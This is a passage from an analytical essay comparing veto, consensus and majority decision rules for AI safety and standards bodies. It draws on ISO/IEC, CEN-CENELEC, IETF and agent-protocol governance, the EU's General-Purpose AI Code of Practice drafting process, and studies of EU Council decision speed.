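A hold-out blocks a proposal in order to extract a concession or gain time, not because the proposal is wrong. Narrow triggers and written reasons make this harder to disguise. If a member may object to a testing rule only on listed technical grounds, it can't openly demand a later reporting deadline in return for its vote. A release board could base its triggers on the intolerable-risk thresholds that many AI companies committed at the 2024 Seoul summit to set, which Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* discusses. But someone must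 judge whether an objection meets the trigger. If the objector judges, a hold-out needs only a plausible excuse, and if the other members judge, the objector can only make them reconsider.

Letting a larger majority override a veto limits hold-outs more firmly. If four votes could override E in the committee of five, E could stop a majority of three but not the other four together. But the same rule would defeat D's lone objection to a dangerous model, the case behind the argument from irreversible harm. The emergency button in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* is a compromise, since one group can stop the work, but only until a review.

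Capture is harder to prevent. *Dial E* concedes that governments could use vetoes to suppress research into their own wrongdoing. A company that appoints the veto holder may also choose someone who rarely objects, in which case a perceptive adviser without a veto might be more useful. The paper's safeguards include fixed terms, appeals to a separate board and yearly reviews of every veto. Affected communities would also appoint their own representatives, who would receive pay and independent legal advice. The paper argues that imperfect governance is better than none, but that is no reason to prefer a veto to a majority vote. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, which supports mandatory reviews of frontier models, warns that politicised decisions may also let more dangerous models reach the market.

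The usual remedy for deadlock is to choose in advance what happens if the body can't decide. When a university receives defence funding, *Dial E* gives the veto committee thirty days to decide, after which the default is permission. Members who want the money could therefore win by delaying. The draft treaty's emergency limits have the same weakness, because they lapse after thirty days if either government refuses to renew them.

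Organisations already use each type of device somewhere, though mostly not to limit one member's veto on a safety decision.

| Device | In use | Only on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow triggers | Export controls, which list the technologies that need a licence | *Dial E*'s triggers for military uses of research |
| Written reasons | ISO/IEC ballots, which ignore negative votes without technical comments | *Dial E*'s public record of each veto |
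| Expiry dates | Intelsat, whose extra voting requirement fell after sixty days | Chip rules that last about three months |
| Override by a larger majority | The US Congress, which can override the president by two-thirds in each house | A majority of approvers extending chip rules despite a hold-out |
| Default chosen in advance | US research ethics boards, without whose approval a study cannot begin | The chips' baseline ruleset |

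*Dial E* cites export controls, ethics boards and nuclear inspections as proof that vetoes can restrain dangerous technology. Export licensing and ethics boards do block projects, but a government or a committee holds that power rather than an individual member, and ethics boards consider only the risks to people taking part in a study. The paper also credits nuclear inspections with helping to keep the number of nuclear-armed states to nine, when some models predicted more than twenty. This example is even weaker, because the International Atomic Energy Agency can only report violations to the UN Security Council. The paper acknowledges that states with individual vetoes there can use them to shield themselves and their allies.

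## The case for consensus without an individual veto

Nobody has to use a voluntary standard, so standards bodies have a practical reason to want more than a bare majority. In the committee of five, C, D and E could outvote the two AI companies, A and B, but the companies could then ignore the standard. If each company could veto the draft, though, the committee might never finish a standard. Supporters of consensus without a veto hope to avoid both outcomes.

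ISO and IEC give much the same reason for their own procedure. In their rules, they treat consensus as necessary for standards "that will be accepted and widely used", and ask committees to allow enough time before the final vote to resolve significant technical disagreements.

### Acceptance by those who apply the standard

Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, defend private consensus standards as a "second-best" way to govern AI. Ideal governance would be democratically accountable, expert, quick to adapt and cheap to enforce, but these aims conflict. Public accountability takes time, detailed rules go out of date, and the people who know a technology best often have different interests from the public. They therefore compare standards bodies with real alternatives, mainly government regulation. They argue that standards bodies can draw on people who work with the technology,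 respond faster when it changes and operate across borders. Because adoption is voluntary, several standards can compete, and users can learn which works best.

They accept that standards bind nobody and that industry may capture the process, but think that careful institutional design and government support can make both problems manageable. They compare standards with regulation, so their argument supports having standards bodies more than it supports any particular voting rule inside them. The argument from acceptance is also weaker when a standard has legal effects. Companies that follow a harmonised standard, which the European Commission requests, are presumed to comply with EU law, and companies that ignore it lose that presumption.

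The history of the internet offers mixed evidence on whether broad agreement on a standard leads people to use it. Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026), in *From TCP/IP to MCP*, recall that in the 1980s ISO and an international telecommunications body developed OSI, a rival to the internet's TCP/IP protocols. National delegations negotiated it, and the European Community, IBM and other large organisations endorsed it. Reconciling their interests made the specifications so complex that engineers struggled to build compatible systems. By the early 1990s many of the OSI committees were organising their own work by email over TCP/IP, and the OSI protocols later disappeared from use. The decision process was only part of the reason, because TCP/IP also had a head start in universities and its developers insisted on working software. But a committee that tries to satisfy every interest can end up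 with a standard that has official support and few users.

Agreement among engineers doesn't guarantee that a standard will be used either. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains most of the internet's protocols, published a standard for encrypted web connections, HTTPS, in 2000. In 2017, half of the most popular websites still did not use it by default. Website owners had to pay for certificates and found the set-up difficult. Free certificates, browser warnings and a US government requirement for federal websites made it widespread.

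### Ballots at ISO and IEC

At ISO and IEC, committee members first have eight to sixteen weeks to comment on a draft, and the committee must respond to every comment. If the leadership then wants to proceed without a meeting, any two participating members can insist on one. Once the chair finds consensus, all national standards bodies have twelve weeks to vote on the draft. A six-week vote on the final text follows, unless the first vote succeeded and the text needs no technical changes. Sustained opposition has no special status in these ballots.

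The two-thirds threshold applies only to the votes of participating members, while the one-quarter limit on negative votes applies to the votes of all national bodies. Suppose 24 participating members vote, 17 for and 7 against. The draft meets the two-thirds threshold with 71 per cent support, but it fails because 29 per cent of the votes are negative. If six national bodies from outside the committee also vote yes, the negative share falls to 7 out of 30, or 23 per cent, and the draft passes. When only participating members vote, a draft needs at least three-quarters in favour to stay within the one-quarter limit.

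A national body may not vote yes on condition that the committee changes the text. It must instead vote no and give technical reasons. This rules out an open bargain over its vote, though its reasons may still lead to a draft it finds more agreeable. If the final text fails, the committee can revise it, cancel the project or publish it as a Technical Specification, which has lower status than an international standard. The last option gives opponents less reason to hold out, because they may not be able to stop the text from being published.

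Opponents can also try to delay a project. ISO (2026) wrote to its members that a single ISO/IEC rule book would take effect on 5 October 2026, replacing the separate supplements for ISO, IEC and JTC 1, the parent committee of SC 42. Projects must now reach approval within 36 months. International standards can get one extension of up to twelve months, and projects that miss the deadline lapse automatically. The deadline gives a chair a reason to stop waiting for the last objector, but a group too small to win a ballot might also prolong the discussion beforehand until the project lapses.

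### European votes by country and population

The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, have a joint committee on AI, which has fallen behind schedule on the standards for the AI Act. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026), the chair first seeks unanimity on a draft and, failing that, consensus. If doubt remains, a majority of the national members in the committee can decide, and the committee records any sustained opposition.

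The draft then goes out for a twelve-week public enquiry, during which the national members also vote. The committee must decide what to do about each comment. If the vote is positive and the committee accepts no technical changes, it may publish the standard straight away. Otherwise the members hold an eight-week formal vote on the final text. They must justify negative votes and cannot attach conditions to positive ones.

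CEN adopts a standard if at least 55 per cent of the votes cast are in favour and the countries in favour have at least 65 per cent of the population of all countries voting. CENELEC requires a simple majority of votes and 71 per cent of weighted votes, with weights from 3 for Malta and Iceland to 29 for the largest countries. Both can also count the votes of members from the European Economic Area (EEA) separately. For most standards, they do this only if the first count fails, and the draft can still pass on the second. They always do both counts for standards that the Commission has requested.

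If all 34 members vote on a standard requested by the Commission and three large countries oppose it, the 31 votes in favour easily meet the requirements based on the number of votes. The outcome then depends on the weighted shares.

| Countries against | Rules used | Weighted support, all members | Weighted support, EEA members | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Italy | CEN | 66.4% | 53.7% | referred to CEN's Technical Board |
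| Germany, France, Italy | CENELEC | 78.9% | 73.9% | adopted, binding on all members |
| Germany, Türkiye, UK | CEN | 62.1% | 81.7% | adopted, binding on EEA members and others that voted yes |
| Germany, Türkiye, UK | CENELEC | 78.9% | 91.3% | adopted, binding on all members |

In the first case, the Technical Board would look for consensus and, if it found none, hold a final weighted vote of the EEA members. Germany, France and Italy could win that vote if nobody changed sides. If the Commission had not requested the standard, CEN would have adopted it on the first count despite their opposition. Germany, the largest EEA country, has about 18 per cent of the EEA members' population, so it could not block a standard alone if everybody voted.

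Either CEN or CENELEC leads each project, depending on which has the joint committee's secretariat, and the lead organisation's voting rules apply. The committee can move a project to the other organisation by simple majority if it thinks the content fits better there. In the example, moving the project from CEN to CENELEC would turn a likely rejection into adoption.

National standards bodies that vote against a European standard and lose must still publish it as a national standard, normally within six months, and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. Businesses remain free not to use it.

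### Rough consensus at the IETF

In 1992 the computer scientist David Clark summed up the IETF's approach: "We reject: kings, presidents and voting. We believe in: rough consensus and running code." The IETF has no members, and anybody can join its working groups. Participants often hum to show what they support, but the chair decides when the group has reached rough consensus and must make sure the group has addressed objections.

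A vote would be hard to run fairly in a group with open entry, because a company could win by sending more employees. In RFC 7282, the IETF's 2014 guidance on rough consensus, Pete Resnick argues that consensus depends on whether the group has dealt with the reasons for objecting. A group might therefore have rough consensus with five people in favour and a hundred against, and might lack it with the numbers reversed.

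Suppose the committee of five uses rough consensus for a draft that gives outside testers seven weeks with a new model. A objects that testers might leak the model's weights. The others could accommodate A by changing the draft to require that all testing take place on the company's own computers. Or they could address the objection without accommodating it, by looking into the risk and explaining why the draft's existing security requirements are sufficient. The chair can then proceed even if A disagrees with the explanation. Under unanimity, A could have held the testing period to three weeks.

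Suppose all but one member of a body support a draft standard. The dissenter points out that it covers new models but not updates, so a company could submit a weak model for testing and later replace it with a much stronger one. If nobody can answer this objection, the chair shouldn't declare rough consensus, even though only one member objects. A sound objection can therefore count for more than it would in a majority vote.

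Rough consensus works best when evidence or a working prototype can show who is right. A and E might agree on how many dangerous flaws a seventh week of testing would find and still disagree about whether finding them is worth the delay. More evidence would not settle that disagreement, so the chair would have to decide how much weight to give each side.

The method also suits standards better than release reviews. If the committee wrongly dismisses E's point about updates, it can amend the standard later, but a board that wrongly dismisses a warning about a model may be unable to undo the release.

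At the IETF, a participant who thinks a chair has brushed aside an objection can appeal, eventually to the Internet Engineering Steering Group, which gives final approval to standards, and then to the Internet Architecture Board. A committee of ten randomly selected participants appoints the members of both bodies. One way to qualify for selection is to have attended three of the previous five IETF meetings. Twenty eligible participants can petition for a recall committee, which can remove a leader by a three-quarters majority. Recall applies to the senior leaders who hear appeals, but not to the working-group chairs whose decisions are appealed.

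### How agent-protocol bodies decide

AI agent protocols are common formats that let AI agents communicate with each other or use outside tools. They are mainly for compatibility, but they also affect security. Google started one of them, Agent2Agent (A2A), and gave it to the Linux Foundation in June 2025. According to *Agentic Analysis for Agentic Infrastructure* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), A2A is governed by a steering committee of eight company representatives, and contested decisions go to a vote on the software platform GitHub. Uncontested proposals need no vote, so silence in effect counts as assent. This saves time, but people who would have objected may not have been following the discussion.

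Wang and Zhang compare A2A with ERC-8004, a standard for identifying AI agents on the Ethereum blockchain. ERC-8004's participants and editors use rough consensus with no formal votes, and anyone may deploy the standard. The main software went live in January 2026, although the proposal was still a draft in March. No single objector could block the release, but the group couldn't delay it through discussion either.

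One study used an AI model to classify 4,323 contributions to the discussions of ERC-8004 and A2A. Participation was similarly unequal in both, even though ERC-8004 is open to everyone and companies run A2A. Participants in ERC-8004 agreed with each other more often on shared themes, relative to the size of the group. But only 142 contributions came from ERC-8004, and a small discussion may look more cohesive because a larger share of its participants talk about the same things.

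Bucknall and colleagues find that authority is strongly concentrated in the Agentic AI Foundation, a part of the Linux Foundation that A2A joined in August 2026. The Agentic AI Foundation also looks after the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the most widely used agent protocol, which Anthropic created to connect AI agents to outside tools. Eight companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, have the highest level of membership, the most the charter allows. Each appoints one member of the governing board. All the companies at the next level share a single seat, and lower levels have none. Only the top eight have seats on the technical committee.

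For the foundation's first three years, Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block can each veto changes to the charter, new rules, additional top-level seats and new projects. A veto leaves the present distribution of power in place, which protects the companies that already have it. Bucknall and colleagues found no similar veto or limit on seats at comparable Linux Foundation projects. MCP itself has two lead maintainers with lifetime appointments and ultimate authority over the protocol. Only they can propose changes to how it makes decisions, including changes that would reduce their own power.

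In April 2026 the company OX Security disclosed a weakness in MCP. An attacker who could alter a program's configuration could make the program run harmful commands on the user's computer. One proposed fix would have let programs start only verified tools, so existing tools of this type would not have started until their developers adapted them. Anthropic replied that the design assumes trustworthy configurations and that application developers are responsible for safeguards, and MCP's security policy was updated to clarify this. Anthropic seems to have addressed the objection without accommodating it, and its reply may have been reasonable. But everyone who leads MCP works for one of the same eight companies, and outsiders have no procedure for removing them. Bucknall and colleagues don't claim that anyone has abused this authority, and they acknowledge that concentrated control could make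 it easier to put security first.

### Chairs and well-funded participants

Some critics say consensus hides power instead of spreading it. Because ISO and IEC let a committee's leadership judge whose opposition counts, a chair who wants a draft to pass can discount an opponent. In a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, a secretariat provided by a national member nominates the chair.

The later ballots limit this power. A chair who pushes ahead against the wishes of seven of 24 countries will probably lose the vote at ISO or IEC. But a ballot doesn't protect an organisation without a vote, and it doesn't directly stop a chair from delaying a draft by insisting on more discussion. Members can appeal to a higher board, but that also takes time. The IETF has no ballot of participants to check the chair, so it depends more on appeals and on the people who hear them.

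Money also affects who takes part. Companies pay people to work on IETF standards full-time, although these people officially participate as individuals. According to research that Bucknall and colleagues cite, the most influential tenth of contributors wrote between 32 and 42 per cent of the IETF's draft documents from 2010 to 2019. Writing a draft lets contributors choose the starting point, but they don't decide the outcome, since they still have to deal with objections.

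Consensus may even favour well-funded participants more than voting does. Casting a vote takes little time, but an objector at ISO or IEC has to state the objection at minuted meetings and maintain it as the draft changes. If E's only technical expert runs out of time or travel money, the opposition is no longer sustained, even if nobody has answered it. Companies A and B can keep sending people as long as they like. A committee could reduce this advantage by paying for E's participation, or by requiring the chair to deal with written objections whether or not the objectors attend.

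### People outside the committee

Another criticism is that participants may agree on a standard without the agreement of everyone it affects. ISO and IEC make each national body responsible for taking account of all the interests concerned in its country. CEN and CENELEC let approved organisations representing consumers, small businesses, and social and environmental groups send observers to committees. If such an organisation keeps objecting, the committee must record its opposition, but the organisation has no vote, so E would have less formal power there than in the committee of five.

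Weighting votes by population doesn't fully solve the problem. A national standards body casts its country's whole weight, no matter how many people there disagree. If company experts dominate the national discussion, they can decide how to cast a vote whose weight comes from millions of people who have never heard of the standard.

Anybody can take part in the IETF, and governments have no reserved seats. Critics cited by Bucknall and colleagues say that its confrontational working style discourages non-profit organisations from taking part. A few thousand people, who are not representative of the public, make decisions about infrastructure that billions use.

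Mueller and Yoo would reply that the realistic alternative also has faults, since the people best placed to represent society's values often lack the technical knowledge to write workable rules. That is a good reason to include engineers, but not to let them judge whether they have answered the public's objections. Individual vetoes don't help people outside the committee either, unless someone who represents them holds one. A consensus process can at least consider a good argument from someone without a vote, as the European public enquiry allows, though the committee's members still decide whether it changes the draft.

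## The case for majority votes or one accountable decision-maker

Answering every substantial objection takes time, and someone still has to judge when the answers are good enough. Advocates of majority voting would openly give that decision to whichever side has more votes. Others would give it to one named person who is accountable for the result. Under either arrangement, committee members can argue against a proposal, but none can block it alone.

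### Adding up the costs of a voting rule

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock set out the classic argument against requiring unanimity in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In chapter 6, *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they ask which rule people would choose before knowing what the group will vote on. Each person faces two kinds of cost. External costs are the losses from decisions others make against that person's wishes, and they fall as the required number of votes rises, reaching zero under unanimity. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and they rise with the required number of votes. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two.

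Decision costs rise steeply near unanimity because of bargaining. If three votes out of five are enough and B asks too much for its vote, the others can turn to C. If all five must agree, nobody can replace B, and every member has a reason to be stubborn. Even a small step away from unanimity helps. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a later chapter, Buchanan and Tullock mention towns where an exception from the zoning rules needs the consent of 80 per cent of the property owners in an area, which is much easier to get than everyone's.

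A rough calculation for the committee of five shows how the two costs interact. Suppose a member dislikes a proposal, and each of the other four is equally likely to vote for or against it. Those four can vote in 16 ways, and the proposal passes by simple majority in five of them. If being outvoted counts as a loss of 16 points for the member, the expected external cost is 5 points. The decision costs in the table are invented, but they rise faster near unanimity, as Buchanan and Tullock expect.

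| Votes required | External cost | Decision cost | Total | Total if delay costs twice as much | Total if being outvoted costs ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 15 | 150 |
| 2 | 11 | 1 | 12 | 13 | 111 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 9 | 52 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 11 | 15 |
| 5 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 24 | 12 |

In the ordinary case, the best threshold is four votes. When a technology changes quickly, each month of negotiation does more damage, because the old rule fits new systems less and less well. Doubling the harm from delay makes three votes the best threshold. If a wrong decision could do severe and permanent damage, the harm from being outvoted is much greater, and unanimity becomes best once that harm is over seven times as large as in the ordinary case. If delay is twice as harmful and being outvoted is ten times as harmful, the best threshold is four votes again.

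Buchanan and Tullock make the same exception for severe harm. They expect people to insist on something close to unanimity before a group can take away their property rights. They also see nothing special about a simple majority, and doubt that 51 per cent is much better than 49. Their argument supports thresholds below unanimity in most cases, but not majority rule in particular.

### Harm from acting and harm from delay

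The effect of a threshold, like that of a veto, depends on what happens if a proposal fails. The harm from releasing a dangerous model is an external cost, which favours a high threshold. Buchanan and Tullock count failure to reach agreement as a decision cost, so the harm from having no testing rule favours a low threshold. Someone who fears a catastrophe could consistently want near-unanimity for approving models and a simple majority for adopting safeguards.

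Their theory fits the use of several rules in one body, because it recommends different thresholds for different kinds of decision. They would also accept a lower threshold for general rules than for measures that single people out. A majority could use a decision about A's model to hurt only A, but a testing rule for all companies would also bind the companies that voted for it.

The theory assumes that people don't know in advance which side they will be on. That is doubtful for a committee on AI standards, where A and B can predict that they will often oppose stricter testing. If C, D and E always voted together for proposals that A disliked, A's expected external cost under a simple majority would be 16 points instead of 5. Buchanan and Tullock accept that their analysis has little relevance where permanent coalitions are predictable and one of them clearly dominates. The companies on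 such a committee might reasonably demand a higher threshold, even if a simple majority would suit most members.

### Majority voting among states

Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, look for voting systems that let states decide efficiently without letting majorities exploit the members they outvote. According to Forethought's summary, they predict that groups of similar states will choose lower voting thresholds. A state has less to fear from a majority with similar aims. States that give more weight to the future should also accept lower thresholds, presumably because they can accept losing a vote now in return for winning later ones.

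On this reasoning, a body of only AI companies could adopt majority voting more easily than the mixed committee of five. But its majority would represent only companies, so agreeing easily would not make their standards safer for other people.

Majority voting on technical matters has some historical support. Forethought describes how international technical unions began to use it in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when unanimity was still the norm for agreements between states. Governments were willing to give up their vetoes because the unions had narrow powers. The technical experts who ran the unions also accepted majority decisions more readily than diplomats did. A committee that sets test procedures resembles those unions more closely than does a committee that decides whether a country may train a powerful model.

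Posner and Sykes think all the major voting systems are unsatisfactory, and suggest that quadratic voting could in theory solve the problem. Members buy votes at a total price equal to the square of the number they cast, so one vote costs one unit and three votes cost nine. A member who cares a great deal about a proposal can then outweigh two or three who care only slightly, without having a veto. Posner and Sykes concede that the system may be too unusual for organisations to adopt soon. In an AI safety body, rich companies could also outspend everyone else unless each member received the same budget.

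### One person who answers for the result

A majority vote still spreads responsibility among several people. Buchanan and Tullock observe that when two people must agree, each is responsible if they fail. With three people, each bears less of that responsibility and is more reluctant to make concessions. Buchanan and Tullock use this to explain why bargaining is harder in larger groups.

It also helps explain the appeal of a single decision-maker. Suppose all five members of the committee have a veto and it adopts no testing rule. A can blame E for asking too much, E can blame A for offering too little, and the other three can blame both. If C alone decides, everyone knows who is responsible for a weak rule or for having none, and whoever appointed C can appoint someone else.

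Delegating decisions to one person also avoids bargaining. In the numerical example, if C decides alone, a colleague who dislikes a proposal loses half the time. The expected external cost is 8 points and the decision cost is zero. A simple majority does slightly better in the ordinary case, with a total of 7 points, but worse when delay counts twice as much, with a total of 9. If being outvoted counts ten times as much, the total is 80 points with C in charge, compared with 12 under unanimity.

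Buchanan and Tullock are wary of such delegation. They argue that it makes sense if the common good is easy to identify and the decision-maker pursues it. If people's interests differ, those whom the decisions might harm have good reason to keep a vote. AI safety involves both kinds of question. An expert may be well placed to judge whether a safeguard works, but has no special authority to decide how much delay or expense it justifies.

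Accountability also depends on who can remove the decision-maker. The chief executive of an AI company may take advice from safety staff and then decide alone, but answers to the company's directors, not the public.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU used a similar arrangement for its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that helps developers of models such as those behind ChatGPT comply with the AI Act. Thirteen independent experts wrote it. About a thousand participants could comment on the drafts, but none had a vote or a veto.

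On 30 July 2024, the AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, invited people to take part. It appointed the experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. Nearly 1,000 people, including AI developers, other businesses, campaigners and academics, attended the first online plenary on 30 September, according to the Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). Participants could comment during meetings or in writing within two weeks, according to its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The chairs then wrote the next draft. Member state governments followed the work through the AI Board. From 23 October, model developers had separate workshops with the chairs.

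The chairs published their first draft in mid-November and received 354 written submissions on it. The second draft came out on 19 December and the third on 11 March 2025. The third contained two commitments for all developers and sixteen more for those with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

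The final text appeared on 10 July, just over nine months after the first plenary. That was ten weeks after the AI Act's deadline of 2 May, but three weeks before developers' obligations began on 2 August. European harmonised standards on AI, which national standards bodies vote on, were behind schedule at the time. Those standards cover many more kinds of system, so the lack of votes does not fully explain the difference in speed.

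Few people drafted the Code, but responsibility for it was not entirely clear. Nine of the drafters, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put their names to the safety chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). But the Commission had appointed them, and both it and the AI Board had to approve the result. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, called the Code "co-designed by AI stakeholders" in a statement reported by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Someone unhappy with a clause could therefore blame the experts, the Commission or the companies.

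### What changed between the drafts

*Coded for Privileged Access*, a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory with LobbyControl, describes how the third draft weakened the second. The law firms William Fry and Gilbert + Tobin compared the final text with what came before.

| Subject | Change | Version | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | from the list of risks developers must assess to a list for possible consideration | third draft | weaker |
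| Datasets obtained from others | from a copyright check to "reasonable efforts" to obtain information | third draft | weaker |
| Datasets obtained from others | removal of the remaining check | final text | weaker |
| Output that infringes copyright | from a ban on infringing uses to reasonable efforts to reduce the risk | third draft | weaker |
| Output that infringes copyright | new duty to install technical safeguards | final text | stronger |
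| Machine-readable refusals by copyright holders | from "best efforts" to a firm duty to comply | final text | stronger |
| Websites that persistently infringe copyright | new threshold before developers must try to exclude them from data collection | final text | slightly weaker |

The final text also kept a requirement to let external evaluators examine the most advanced models, which Verfassungsblog (2025) calls controversial. A non-profit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the technology industry had resisted external evaluation. If each company had held a veto, any one could have insisted on removing the requirement.

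The third draft had sixteen safety commitments and the final text has ten, but the count is a poor measure of stringency because one commitment can combine several earlier ones. On copyright, the law firm Freshfields concluded that the final version "significantly raises the bar".

### Lobbying the drafters

A company that wants to change a text has fewer people to persuade when only a few experts write it. The change on discrimination is the clearest sign of such influence. Google and Microsoft both asked, in identical wording, for that risk to become optional, and the third draft made it optional. This doesn't prove that they caused the change, since the chairs may have had other reasons.

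Companies also had better access to the chairs. Fifteen US companies made up nearly half of those invited to the developers' workshops, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. About 350 other organisations had to rely on crowded online meetings, where they submitted questions in advance, reacted to speakers with emojis and could not unmute themselves. Sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that the AI Office never distributed the minutes of the developers' workshops, although it had promised to. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft.

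*Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that a Commission spokesperson denied any "structural favouring" and said that everybody had used the same channels. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own statement that developers attended dedicated workshops in addition to the plenary.

The pressure continued after the third draft, and in April 2025 the US government's mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, wrote that the Commission had given leading US companies private meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. This is an opinion piece, but Paul Nemitz had been a director at the Commission until that year. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reports that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also complained to the European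 Ombudswoman about conflicts of interest in the drafting. The two groups' investigation had found that consultants helping the AI Office run the process had business ties to companies such as Microsoft and Google.

Despite this pressure, the final text strengthened some duties that the third draft had relaxed. Companies could influence the drafters but couldn't dictate the text, and copyright holders also gained some of what they wanted. The Commission could have made the process fairer without giving anyone a vote, by publishing the minutes of every private meeting and giving all participants the latest text at the same time.

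### Companies that refuse to comply

A majority or a single drafter can adopt a rule that some companies then ignore. Maggi and Morelli (2003), in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, model this problem for states that nobody can force to follow a collective decision. In their model, unanimity is the best system under a wide range of conditions. An outvoted state can carry on as before, so a rule that every state supports needs less enforcement.

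Organisations that decide by majority may have to offer members something in return for the risk of being outvoted. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans studied international organisations created between 1945 and 2014 and found that formal rights to leave were more common under majority or weighted voting than under unanimity. They interpret these rights as insurance for weaker members.

Signing the EU's Code was voluntary, and some companies used this as leverage. Meta's top lobbyist had said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google had cast doubt on its participation. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Code would be "a joke" if the big developers stayed out. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that some EU officials strengthened these companies' position by treating their signatures as the measure of success. If several large developers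 had refused together, they might have had a veto in practice.

Most of the companies eventually signed. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported on 1 August that the first signatories included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral. Meta had announced on 18 July that it would not sign. TechInformed reported that xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticised the rest of the Code as "overreach", and that no Chinese company was on the list.

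By September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, down from 28 in April. None of the organisations no longer listed was a major AI developer. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were still on the list, and Meta was still absent. Meta's refusal to sign had not stopped the Code from taking effect for everyone else, as a formal veto would have.

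Companies had a strong reason to sign, because the AI Act binds them either way and those that don't sign must show by other means that they comply. Signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Nemitz and Oueslati point out that the Commission can even give the Code general validity without the companies' signatures. Maggi and Morelli's model leaves out this kind of outside enforcement. A private standards body with no such law behind it would have more trouble keeping the companies it outvoted.

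Signing the code also does not guarantee that a company will follow it. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the earliest date the Commission could begin enforcement, so there has been little time to learn whether signatories obey the rules any better than Meta does.

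## Whether more vetoes make committees slower

In arguing for lower thresholds, Buchanan and Tullock assume that agreement takes much longer when every member must consent. Researchers have tested versions of this assumption on parliaments, the Council of the EU and internet engineers. Hospital ethics boards provide further evidence. Nobody randomly assigned decision rules to similar committees, so each result depends on how well the study separates the effect of the rule from other differences.

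### Coalition parties and labour laws

In a coalition government, each party is usually a veto player, because the others need its votes. In *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies*, Tsebelis (1999) tested his theory on significant labour laws in Western Europe. The data supported his prediction that governments with more parties, or with parties further apart ideologically, would produce fewer such laws.

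He also accounted for how long each government lasted and how far its views differed from the previous government's. A coalition that collapses after six months has had little time to legislate, and a government that agrees with its predecessor has little to change, even if nobody could block it.

The study counts laws, so it measures speed only indirectly. A coalition that passes two labour laws instead of four may have argued longer over each one, or may have attempted only two. The count also depends on which laws the researcher considers significant.

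### Unanimity and majority voting in the EU Council

Studies of the Council directly measure the time from the European Commission's proposal to the governments' decision. The treaty article a proposal is based on determines whether it needs unanimity or a qualified majority.

Schulz and König (2000), in *Institutional Reform and Decision-Making Efficiency in the European Union*, analysed 5,183 proposals for binding laws made between 1984 and 1994. The median proposal took 156 days, but one on exemptions from value added tax took almost ten years. Proposals that needed unanimity took about 4.8 times as long as comparable ones that needed only a majority. Giving the European Parliament a formal role nearly quadrupled the time. Directives, which each country must turn into national law, took 81 per cent longer than other instruments.

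Schulz and König attribute longer delays under unanimity to a larger core, the set of defaults that no proposal can defeat. In the simplest model, a proposal either passes at once or never passes. They add the assumption that governments try to win over a reluctant colleague with concessions on other matters, and that this takes time. A larger core should then mean more bargaining and longer delays. Häge (2012) points out that the underlying theory makes no explicit prediction about duration, so a long delay under unanimity is consistent with the theory but doesn't confirm every part of it.

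During a proposal's first 300 days, the Council was much more likely to decide it if a majority was enough. After that, the chance of a decision was about the same under either rule. Perhaps the proposals still pending by then could not attract even a majority.

The Council also became slower overall while majority voting was spreading. The median time rose from 144 days for proposals made in 1989 to 392 days for those made in 1993. Parliament's larger role explained some of the increase, but much of it remained unexplained.

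Golub (1999), in *In the Shadow of the Vote?*, studied 1,141 directives proposed from 1974 onwards and found that from 1974 to 1979, those subject to majority voting took 74 per cent less time than those requiring unanimity. Many scholars had expected little difference in the 1970s, because they believed that the Luxembourg Compromise, the 1966 agreement behind the Council's unanimity norm, had left majority voting only on paper until 1987. Golub and Ovádek (2024), in *Informal procedures, institutional change, and EU decision-making*, recall that a 1974 summit in Paris produced an informal agreement to renounce the compromise, which may explain the gap. Directives subject to majority voting may also have passed faster because the treaties allowed it mainly on subjects where governments found it easier to agree.

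After 1979 the advantage of majority voting shrank to 13 per cent. Directives needing unanimity took 38 per cent longer than before, but those needing only a majority took more than four times as long. Golub attributes the change to Margaret Thatcher, who became British prime minister that year and threatened to obstruct decisions until she got a better deal on the EU budget. On this account, Britain alone slowed decisions that it had no formal power to block.

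| Study | Laws studied | Period | Time under unanimity, relative to majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schulz and König | all binding laws | 1984–94 | 4.8 times as long |
| Golub | directives | 1974–79 | 3.9 times as long |
| Golub | directives | 1979–93 | 1.15 times as long |

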